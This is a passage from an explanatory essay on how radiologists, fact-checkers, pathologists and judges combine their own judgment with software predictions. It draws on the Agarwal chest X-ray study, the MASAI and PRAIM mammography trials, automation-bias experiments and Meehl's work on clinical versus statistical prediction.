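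| 3 | 35 | Read 50 patients without the program, then again with it | A second reading may differ simply because it is the second |

Memory does not seem to have biased the results of the second design. Radiologists shifted their assessments towards a prediction that was on the screen, but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session.

The participants also seem to have taken the task seriously. They disagreed with the specialists in about 19% of cases, as did the hospital radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients. Giving some participants the chance to win a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The participants also didn't start with a low opinion of the program. The researchers had shown them its track record and 50 example predictions, and in a survey at the end only 16% called it inaccurate.

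### Help in some cases and harm in others

The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. The program scored 0.85, and guessing would score 0.5. A statistical formula that combined the program's prediction with the radiologist's own scored 0.88, higher than 86% of the radiologists did, so the program and the radiologists each had information that the other lacked.

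When radiologists saw the program's predictions, the average distance between their probability and the program's shrank by 18%, but their answers came no closer to the specialists' verdict. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was about 0.226 without the program and 0.003 higher with it, a difference well within the margin of error. They also took about 4% longer with the program. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

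The average effect was zero because fairly large gains and losses offset each other. Radiologists became more accurate when the program gave a finding a probability below 20%, and less accurate when it gave one between about 20% and 60%. The program helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident, and usually right, that the finding was absent.

A person who used the predictions correctly would not show this pattern. Extra information can mislead her in a particular case, but it can't make her worse on average over a class of cases, because she could always ignore it. The losses must come from some error in combining the two sources.

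### Why underweighting good advice is safe and double counting is not

Agarwal and colleagues' version of Grether's equation is

log odds with the program = *b* × evidence from the program + *d* × log odds without the program

The program's evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. For someone who reasons perfectly, *b* and *d* both equal 1. Automation neglect means that *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias means that it is larger.

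How much evidence a program's probability provides depends on which patients the radiologist compares. Across all patients, the evidence equals the log odds of the program's probability minus the log odds of the base rate. But the radiologist has already looked at the X-ray, so she should compare only patients whose X-rays look the same to her. A radiologist with signal dependence neglect uses the figure for all patients instead.

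Automation neglect by itself cannot make advice harmful. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, and the correct probability after seeing the program's prediction is 40%. With a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 1, she will say 24%. If her threshold for ordering a follow-up is between 20% and 24%, she will now order one, as would someone who reasoned perfectly. If her threshold is higher, her decision stays the same, so she is no worse off than without the program. Automation bias is riskier because she can overshoot the correct probability. With a *b* of 2, she would say 64%, so at a threshold of 50% she would order a follow-up that the correct probability doesn't justify.

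The proof requires *d* to be exactly 1. If *d* were 0.88, a prediction with no new information would still move her from 20% to 23%, because she would be discounting her own evidence as well. This would lead to a wrong decision only if her threshold were between 20% and 23%.

Signal dependence neglect can do much more damage because it can move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the base rate is 20%, the radiologist's own estimate is 20% and the program gives 60%. Compared with the base rate, 60% looks like strong evidence for the finding, since its log odds are 0.41 and the base rate's are −1.39, a difference of 1.79. But suppose the patient has a shadow that nearly always leads the program to give a high probability. Among patients with this shadow, the program gives 60% for 41 in 100 of those who have the finding and 50 in 100 of those who don't. For a radiologist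 who has seen the shadow, a prediction of 60% is then slight evidence against the finding, with a log likelihood ratio of −0.2.

The correct log odds are −1.39 − 0.2 = −1.59, or 17%. With Agarwal and colleagues' estimates (*b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88) and the evidence taken from all patients, the radiologist arrives at 0.26 × 1.79 + 0.88 × (−1.39) = −0.75, or 32%. She has raised her probability by more than half when she should have lowered it slightly.

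| How she combines the two | Her probability |
|---|---|
| She does not see the program | 20% |
| Correctly | 17% |
| Automation neglect only (*b* = 0.26, *d* = 1) | 19% |
| Signal dependence neglect only (*b* = *d* = 1) | 60% |
| Both errors, with the estimated weights | 32% |

Whether the rise to 32% matters depends on her threshold for recommending a follow-up. From the participants' recommendations, the researchers inferred that the median radiologist considers a needless follow-up about half as bad as a missed finding, which implies a threshold of about 33%. With that threshold, she would narrowly decide against a follow-up. A colleague who considers a needless follow-up a third as bad as a missed finding would recommend one at 25%, so the program would lead him to change a correct decision to a wrong one.

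The two errors partly offset each other. If someone persuaded the radiologist to give the program's evidence full weight but did not teach her about the overlap, her estimate would be about 60%. Advice to trust the program more could therefore make her less accurate.

### Evidence for the two errors

To estimate the weights, the researchers needed the correct answer for each case, given all the information available to the radiologist and the program. They trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from the program's predictions and the radiologist's own probabilities for the same patient. They then compared the model's output with the probabilities the radiologist gave when she could see the program's predictions. The estimates come from the 68 radiologists in the second and third designs, because only they had read the same patients' cases both with and without the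 program's predictions.

The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 come from a model in which radiologists ignore the overlap. That model fitted the data far better than two models in which they allow for it. In the model that allows for the overlap most fully, the weights are 0.53 on the program and 1.02 on the radiologist's own judgment. In both cases radiologists give the program too little relative weight, but the size of the shortfall depends on what one assumes about the overlap.

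The direction in which radiologists changed their estimates is simpler evidence. When the program gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, while correct reasoning would have lowered them. A prediction in this range is above the base rate of about 15%, so it looks like evidence of a finding to a radiologist who forgets what she has already seen. Radiologists did lower their estimates when the program was confident that a finding was absent. This doesn't fit another explanation the researchers considered, that fear of lawsuits might make radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower one.

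The researchers also grouped assessments by how ignoring the overlap would affect the way the program's evidence looked. In 25% of assessments, the evidence would still point the right way and not look too strong, and the program reduced the average error by 0.095. In 52%, the evidence would point the right way but look too strong, and the error rose by 0.032. In the remaining 22.5%, it would point the wrong way, and the error rose by 0.042. Weighted by the size of each group, these changes almost cancel out, which explains how a program with useful information could leave average accuracy unchanged.

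Automation neglect is the less certain of the two results. The estimates above use the radiologists' unaided probabilities as reported. When the researchers first converted each one to the frequency with which the finding was actually present, the weights became 0.60 on the program and 0.64 on the radiologist's own judgment, which indicates hardly any automation neglect. The model in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best by a wide margin. In the earlier example, these weights give 55%, so the program would do more harm than under the main estimates.

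### Deciding in advance who reads which X-ray

If radiologists do not gain from the program's predictions, a hospital might use the predictions to assign cases instead. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best assignment. For each probability that the program might give, they compared the program alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who sees the program, and chose the option with the lowest total cost:

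total cost = (cost of a missed finding × expected errors) + cost of the radiologist's time

The researchers treated a false positive as half as bad as a missed finding, in line with the median radiologist's choices, and set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient, about what they had paid. They did not know what a missed finding costs, so they repeated the calculation for a wide range of values.

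For airspace opacity, the program should decide nearly all cases if a missed finding costs less than $100. At $100 per missed finding, a $10 reading is worth its cost only if it prevents the equivalent of one missed finding in every ten patients. As the cost of a missed finding rises, radiologists should read more cases, up to 51%, and they should read most of these without seeing the program's probabilities. The assignment with the fewest errors is better than having a radiologist read every case, and it saves $4.90 per patient.

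Radiologists who see the program's prediction get few cases because using the program alone or a radiologist alone is usually better. When the program is confident that a finding is absent, its prediction helps radiologists, but the program is even more accurate alone. When the program is unsure, radiologists do better than it does, and they do best without seeing its prediction. Radiologists also take as long with the prediction as without it, so showing it to them saves no money.

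This result comes directly from the accuracy the researchers observed, so it would hold even if their equation were wrong. But it does depend on the errors people make. If radiologists reasoned perfectly, the best plan would be to show them the program's prediction in most cases once a missed finding cost well over $100. Even at $10,000, the program should decide 21% of cases alone, because its predictions for them are so certain that a perfect reasoner would never disagree.

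The calculation treats one finding at a time. A radiologist who opens an X-ray to check for airspace opacity will also see the heart, so a hospital can't easily assign one finding to the program and the rest to her. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read a pile of selected difficult cases the same way they read the experiment's mixed pile. They might work harder, or expect more disease than the pile contains. Breast-screening trials with real patients have tested ways of dividing the work between radiologists and programs.

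### The same division with fact-checkers

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) addressed the problem of the selected pile with an online experiment. Members of the public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could use the internet freely and earned more for correct answers. The program was OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The researchers adjusted its probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements given a 70% chance of being true were true.

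In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each with the program's probability in view. When that probability was 50%, so that following the program was no better than guessing, people got 62% right. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to agree with the program. The researchers used these results to predict the best way to divide the work, then tested several divisions on about 2,000 new people in a second stage.

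| Who judges the statements | Correct |
|---|---|
| People who don't see the program's probability | 68.9% |
| People who see it | 72.3% |
| The program alone | 73.3% |
| The program when confident, otherwise people who don't see its probability | 74.7% |
| The program when confident, otherwise people who see it | 74.9% |

As in radiology, the best results came from letting the program decide the cases it was confident about. Showing people its probability for the remaining cases added 0.2 percentage points, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who did not see the probability still knew that 57% of the statements they would get were true, compared with 65% of all statements, because the researchers told them. This experiment tested dividing the work, whereas the radiology paper only calculates the result.

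Unlike the radiologists, the fact-checkers did benefit from the program on average when they had to judge everything. So an organisation that must leave every decision to a person, perhaps for legal reasons, may still gain from showing predictions, depending on the task. The predictions needn't be precise, since people did just as well when the program could give only one of three probabilities, roughly "probably false", "uncertain" and "probably true".

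The two papers also explain the neglect of the program differently. The radiology estimates suggest that people give about the right weight to their own judgment and too little to the program. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave about the right weight to the program and too much to their own impressions. Participants were overconfident, and 29% of the statements they called certainly false were true. Both patterns are automation neglect, because the program gets too little weight relative to the person's own judgment, but they call for different remedies. People who underrate the program need to learn how accurate it is, while overconfident people need to learn how often they are wrong. The fact-checking result depends on extra assumptions about how people combine evidence, and the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

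People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the program's prediction was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. The researchers estimate that this drop in effort reduced accuracy only a little.

### Readers who know their own accuracy

If overconfidence is part of the problem, radiologists with a realistic view of their own accuracy should gain more from the program. Martin (2026) tested this in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, using the data on all 227 radiologists, as a follow-up to an experiment he had co-authored. In that experiment, members of the public judged people's ages from photographs, and those whose confidence matched their accuracy gained more from a program than equally able participants whose confidence did not.

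Martin measured confidence by the probability a radiologist gave her own answer. If she put a finding at 10%, she was 90% confident it was absent. He called her well calibrated if her average confidence was close to the share of her answers that were right. He used 15 findings rather than two. Most are rare, so "absent" is usually correct and accuracy looks high. Accuracy was 90.1% without the program and 90.6% with it.

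Among equally accurate radiologists, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 percentage points more from the program. Among equally calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 points more. These differences are large compared with the average gain of 0.52 points. Calibration alone did not predict how much a radiologist gained. Accurate radiologists tended to be well calibrated but had fewer errors for the program to correct, so the two effects offset each other.

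The result for calibration is fragile. It lost statistical significance when Martin looked only at the first design, which included most of the radiologists, and when he used a different standard measure of calibration. He hadn't registered the analysis in advance. The data also can't show that teaching radiologists about their own accuracy would help, because well-calibrated radiologists may differ from others in ways besides calibration.

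Agarwal and colleagues report that 48% of radiologists became more accurate on the two main findings with the program, and that the weights radiologists placed on both sources differed widely. A hospital that wanted to show the program only to those who benefit would have trouble identifying them in advance. Yu and colleagues' earlier analysis of the same experiment found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would gain.

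### What might change the results

The study's most obvious weak point is its reliance on five specialists for the right answers. For about 30% of the judgments on the two main findings, their average probability was not clearly different from 50%, yet the researchers still had to count the finding as present or absent. Among the clear cases alone, the program still seemed to do harm when it was unsure, so doubt about the right answers does not seem to explain the pattern.

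The program's lead over the radiologists is less robust. On the clear cases, it beat 61% of them rather than 78%. When the researchers used the other participants' average as the standard instead of the specialists', it beat only 43% to 48%. The average effect of its advice stayed close to zero under every standard, ranging from a slight gain to a slight loss. The evidence that the advice didn't help on average is therefore stronger than the evidence for letting this program decide alone, and the exact shares in the delegation calculation are less reliable than the general pattern.

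The program also dates from 2019, and it saw only the image. A newer one that also read the clinical history would reduce the radiologists' advantage. The fact-checking researchers estimated the effect of such an improvement by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best plan still gave people a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements, but it was hardly more accurate than letting the program decide everything. This estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the same probabilities from the old one.

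Nobody told the radiologists whether they or the program had been right, so they had little chance to learn how to use it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used a program in their daily work to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the cases the program flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%.

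Experience clearly changed their behaviour, but this doesn't show that their judgment improved. Accepting 88% of flags is right only if about 88% of them are correct, and radiologists might also accept more flags because they have stopped checking. Some still rejected half of the flags while others accepted nearly all, and unless their patients differed greatly, they cannot all have been right. Patient deaths did not change. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the program had not flagged, 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the program. Some of the original diagnoses may have been false alarms, but treatment can also dissolve a clot within that time, and the patients whom doctors choose to scan again may not be typical.

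## Breast screening that divides the cases between software and readers

Breast-screening services can test a division of work between software and readers on a scale that no laboratory could, because they examine very large numbers of mostly healthy women and later learn which of them had cancer. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. If they find something suspicious, the service may recall the woman for further tests. Fewer than 1 in 100 screened women have cancer, so nearly all second readings are of mammograms that show no cancer. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, software chose which mammograms got a second reading.

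### How MASAI divided the mammograms

About 106,000 women took part between April 2021 and December 2022. Half of them, chosen at random, got the usual two readings without software. For the other half, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. The software gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its scale puts about a tenth of all mammograms at each score.
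2. Mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 go to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 go to two. The second radiologist can see what the first decided, as is usual in that region.
3. The radiologist sees the score from the start. She first reads the images without further help. If the score is 8, 9 or 10, she then sees any marks that the software has placed on suspicious spots.
4. She decides whether to recall the woman. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest scores, her instructions are to recall unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

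This division creates two piles with very different base rates. In earlier studies of the same software, 87–90% of the cancers that screening detected were in mammograms the software scored 10. Radiologists found 244 cancers among the first 40,000 women in the software group. If the same share held here, about 215 of them were among the 4,000 mammograms that two radiologists read, and 29 were among the other 36,000. That is about 1 cancer in 19 mammograms in the first pile and 1 in 1,200 in the second.

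### More cancers found with fewer readings

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The table also includes detection rates from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The number of readings comes from Lång and colleagues' interim results.

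| | With software | Two readers, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings for the first 80,000 women | 46,345 | 83,231 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between two screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one. They tend to be more aggressive, so a screening method that missed more of them would not be worth using, however much reading it saved. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the software group and 93 in the other. The 12% difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence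 (MASAI)* (2021), allowed for at most 20% more interval cancers, so the software group narrowly met the condition for success.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. By the reported figures, radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with the software, 76 more than the 262 found without it. Yet only 11 fewer cancers came to light in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have surfaced later, for example at the next screening, or never. Finding a cancer one round early may save a life, but finding one that would never have caused trouble leads to needless treatment. In the interim results, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some cancers of this kind never do. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer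 nor overdiagnosis.

### Gains from dividing and gains from advice

Almost all of the reduction in work comes from dividing the cases. If 90% of mammograms get one reading and 10% get two, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, which is 45% fewer. The actual reduction was 44%.

The 1.4 extra cancers found per 1,000 women are harder to explain, because removing a second reader doesn't by itself find any cancers. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a second reader found an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. If those cancers are spread over the scores like the others, removing the second reader for scores of 1 to 9 would miss about 12% of them, or 0.05 per 1,000. The division should therefore have had almost no effect on the number of cancers found.

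The most obvious way the software could have helped is through its advice, since radiologists saw its scores and marks. The instruction to recall the top 1%, about 400 of the first 40,000 women, may also have contributed. For those women, the software's score nearly determined the decision. Dividing the cases could also have helped less directly. Radiologists usually find a cancer in about 1 of every 200 mammograms, but in the high-risk pile they found one in 1 of every 19, which should have weakened the low-prevalence effect. They may also have been less tired, since they had half as many readings to do.

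The trial can't separate these causes, because every radiologist in the software group got the sorted piles, the scores and the marks together. A cleaner test would need more groups, such as one with sorted piles but no marks, and one with marks but two readers for every mammogram. Sorting alone would still give radiologists some advice, since a radiologist who knows she is reading the high-risk pile knows that the software rated those mammograms as high risk.

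ScreenTrustCAD, another screening study, came closer to simply dividing the cases between software and readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists did not see the software's results, and that a mammogram with a high enough score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist plus the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. MASAI's much larger gain in detection, 29%, suggests that the software's advice or the concentration of cancers in one pile accounted for much of its improvement. The comparison is rough because the two studies also differ in design.

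### A German study with advice after the verdict

Germany's PRAIM study kept two independent readers for every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results of 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of mammograms as "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed a "safety net" alert only if the radiologist had already judged the mammogram harmless. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The software showed the radiologist nothing for the remaining mammograms.

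| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | One for scores of 1–9, two for a score of 10 | Two for every mammogram |
| Shown before the radiologist's verdict | Risk score, then marks for scores of 8–10 | "Normal" tag or nothing |
| Shown after her verdict | Nothing more | Alert, if she missed something the software found very suspicious |
| Who got the software | Women chosen at random | Whichever mammograms radiologists chose to read with it |
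| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without software | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Women recalled, with and without software | 2.2% and 2.0% (first 80,000 women) | 3.7% and 3.8% |

PRAIM shows the effect of the alerts fairly directly, because they came after the radiologist's own verdict. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their verdict after 1,077 of them. The service recalled 541 of the women in those cases, and 204 of them (38%) had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the software group. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, which is most of the study's gain of 1.0 per 1,000. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

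The "normal" tags raise the question of whether people should check outputs that are almost always right. In the software group, radiologists read 154,891 mammograms with this tag. The service recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, or 94 false alarms for each cancer. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged mammogram, so reading all of them once takes about 84 hours per cancer found, compared with a little over one hour for the other mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without software, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

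The count of 20 may be too low. Among mammograms that radiologists read in their ordinary viewer, the software would have tagged 107,164 as normal, and these contained 25 detected cancers. That is one detected cancer per 4,300 mammograms, compared with one per 7,700 in the software group. Radiologists may have looked less carefully at mammograms with the tag. But the cancer counts are small, and the software group recalled slightly more of these women than the other group did, which doesn't fit simple deference to the tag.

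PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because it was not randomized. Some radiologists used the software to read the mammograms it had labeled "normal" and switched to their usual viewer for the rest, which put more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this by weighting the cases, and the result held up in many checks, but some of the researchers work for the software's maker. In situ cancers made up 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000, so the doubt about overdiagnosis applies here too.

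### Experiments with wrong advice

In screening studies, the advice is mostly right. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested the effect of wrong advice by having 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram is, and saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

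| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. But the table compares correct suggestions with wrong ones, so part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists. The design also encouraged trust. Someone who has seen a system get ten out of ten, and knows nothing else about it, might reasonably expect it to be right about 92% of the time (11/12, by Laplace's rule). It was then right only 70% of the time, so some of the radiologists' deference was a sensible response to a misleading sample.

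Experience protected readers more fully in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the software marked aneurysms (bulges in an artery) that weren't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. The study had only three readers at each level, so it is weak evidence that experts can safely be left on their own with a fallible program.

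Screening software may do more harm when it fails to mark a cancer than when it marks healthy tissue. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham tracked the eyes of ten mammogram readers as they read 60 cases without software and again six weeks later with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on cancers the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. They also spent slightly less time looking at these images. On healthy cases with false marks, they correctly cleared 39% with the software and 21% without it. So the readers dismissed many of the marks but trusted that unmarked images were clear.

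Pathologists showed similarly mixed results. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and, two weeks later, with a program's estimate in view. The program was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. With the program's estimates, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds.

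The researchers also checked which side of 25% each estimate fell on, because a common DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved to the program's side of the line. They were right to do so in 29 cases. In the other 38, they gave up a correct judgment for the program's wrong one. Those 38 cases, 7% of all assessments, were the researchers' measure of automation bias. This measure may overstate the program's influence, because an expert who judges the same image twice will sometimes cross the line without any advice. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it raised their average error from 19 points to 28.

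Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, which is the tendency for a number people have seen to influence their later estimates. In their final answers, the experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the program's. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. More experienced experts shifted their estimates less towards the program's.

### How the same person can defer and discount

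A weight of 0.44 looks like moderate reliance on advice rather than blind deference. Moving about halfway towards advice is sensible if the advice is independent and about as good as one's own estimate, and in other studies people move only about 30% of the way. The researchers also found their experts reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them. This moderate weight is compatible with 7% of judgments being spoiled, because a person who gives all advice the same weight will rely too much on bad advice and too little on good advice.

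If an expert correctly estimates that a sample has 30% tumour cells and the program estimates 10%, the measured weights give her a final answer of 0.55 × 30 + 0.44 × 10, or about 21% (leaving aside the constant in the fitted equation). This moves her to the wrong side of the 25% line, and the researchers would count it as automation bias. If she estimates 40% for another sample whose true figure is 15%, and the program again estimates 10%, her final answer is about 26%. She stays on the wrong side of the line because she gave good advice too little weight. Whether an experimenter called her too trusting or too stubborn would therefore depend on whether they studied only the program's errors or only its successes.

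The form of the advice probably matters too. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists had to combine the program's probability with their own, whereas a mark on the image also affects where a reader looks. She can check a false mark by examining the spot, but if the program fails to mark a cancer, she has no particular spot to examine and may move on before she finds it. People's beliefs about the system also differ between studies, because Dratsch's radiologists saw ten perfect suggestions while other participants saw a realistic track record.

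None of this conflicts with MASAI, because the experiments contained far more software errors than screening does. The software had missed the cancer in 14 of Chen's 60 cases. In MASAI, perhaps 12% of cancers had scores of 1 to 9. If radiologists found 45% fewer of those cancers because of the software, as Chen's readers did with the ones it missed, screening would lose about 5% of the cancers it finds, or 0.3 per 1,000 women. MASAI's gain of 1.4 per 1,000 already includes any such losses. A service could still reduce them by hiding low scores until the radiologist has given her verdict, as PRAIM did with its alerts.

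### The proposal to separate the roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol think that hospitals should stop asking radiologists and software to do the same task together. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to software and sometimes discount its valid findings. In a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, he and Topol proposed giving each its own part of the work. The journal's publisher describes three versions in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025):

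- **AI first:** the software prepares the case, for example by gathering the patient's history from her records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- **Doctor first:** the radiologist makes the diagnosis, and the software drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** the software handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

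A hospital could use more than one version. Rajpurkar gives the example of a trauma centre that puts the software first for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor first when it is teaching new radiologists. He and Topol call for pilot programmes to test these arrangements, and for independent bodies to certify software for clinical use. Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI*, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

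The evidence differs greatly between the versions. Agarwal and colleagues' calculation for chest X-rays and the PRAIM calculation in which nobody reads "normal" mammograms both support case allocation, which is a form of delegation. Putting the software first may not prevent anchoring, because a radiologist can anchor on a summary of the patient's history just as she can on a score. Putting the doctor first protects her judgment from the software, but a program that only drafts the report won't find a cancer she missed.

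MASAI only partly supports the proposal, because a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial with the software's score in front of her, and the combination did well. PRAIM's alerts were also advice, and they led radiologists to 204 cancers. So in breast screening, advice hasn't failed in the way Rajpurkar and Topol want to avoid, at least on average. These studies do support dividing the cases and controlling when the advice appears.

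### Liability, skill and altered base rates

Under case allocation, no clinician sees some of the images, and it is unclear who would be responsible if a cancer among them were missed. Sánchez points out that a clinician who gets advice from software may already be liable for misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, and for ignoring available information if she rejects a right one. Allocating cases to the software would spare her that choice, but would shift the question of liability to the hospital and the software's maker. The courts have had little chance to settle that question. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service (NHS) has only recently received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor, according to a 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites.

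Radiologists might also lose skills that they no longer practise. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced software to point out adenomas. In examinations without the software, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. Different patients or the time of year could explain some of the drop. The Polish doctors had also been working with advice from the software, the arrangement that Rajpurkar and Topol want to replace. A radiologist who reads her own share of cases without help keeps practising, but if the software takes all the easy cases, a trainee may never learn what a normal image looks like.

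The third objection concerns base rates. Across the PRAIM study, radiologists found cancer in 1 of every 160 women. If the software had removed the mammograms it considered normal, the rate among the rest would have been 1 in 70. The higher rate should help radiologists stay alert, but they would also have to change their standard of evidence. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow that is 20 times as likely in a woman with cancer as in one without. In MASAI's low-risk pile, where about 1 woman in 1,200 has a detectable cancer, the shadow would raise the chance of cancer to only 1.6%. In the high-risk pile, where the rate is 1 in 19, the same shadow would raise the chance to 53%.

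The 53% is right only if the shadow is new information. The software analysed the same image, and the shadow may be the reason the mammogram scored 10. If so, the 1 in 19 already reflects the shadow, and the chance of cancer is still about 5%. Signal dependence neglect can therefore return even if the radiologist never sees a score, because she can roughly infer it from the pile she is reading.

Hospitals would also need to check the mammograms that nobody reads, since the software can become less accurate when the images change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography software at 12 NHS sites, the data differed enough from the earlier test data that they had to reset its threshold. An auditor would need an even larger random sample than at the benefits agency. In PRAIM, radiologists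 found cancer in 1 of every 5,800 mammograms that the software considered normal, so she would have to check about 17,400 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one with cancer. Cancer registries will eventually reveal more of the missed cancers, but a service that relied on them could use a badly set threshold for two years before finding out.

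## Bail judges who may overrule a risk score

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' forecasts, such as who would violate parole, with those of a formula that combined a few facts about each person. The formula nearly always did as well or better. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reached the same conclusion in 1989 from almost 100 comparisons. In 2000, Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on how they counted, the formula was clearly better in 33–47% of the studies and the experts in 6–16%. Experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, even though the interview gave them extra information.

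Most of these studies compared an expert working alone with a formula working alone, so they don't show whether an expert who sees the formula's answer should be free to change it.

### The broken-leg argument

Meehl himself supplied the best-known case for exceptions. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday. The professor has just broken his leg, and his cast won't fit into a cinema seat. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. As an argument for letting experts overrule, it runs as follows:

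1. A rule uses only the facts that its designers built into it.
2. In some cases, a fact that the rule leaves out all but settles the outcome.
3. The expert who handles the case will sometimes know that fact.
4. An expert who departs from the rule only when she knows such a fact will be right more often than the rule.
5. Therefore experts should be free to depart from the rule when they think a case is an exception.

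The first four steps are hard to deny, but the fifth doesn't follow from them, because step 4 is about an expert who knows a decisive fact and step 5 is about any expert who thinks she knows one. The argument also needs the premise that experts can tell real broken legs from facts that merely look important.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout likewise argued in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005) that people who follow a good rule except when they see reason not to tend to do worse than people who always follow it. Meehl's example of a fact that justifies overruling a formula was a broken leg, which is rare, obvious and decisive, but most facts that strike an expert as special are none of these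 things.

Some cases are exceptions that a statistical system gets wrong. Whether experts reduce errors by overruling the system depends on how often their objections are right and how often they are wrong, and these rates may differ from one court or clinic to the next. American bail hearings are a good place to measure them, because judges there often see a risk score and may overrule it.

### What judges see and what nobody sees

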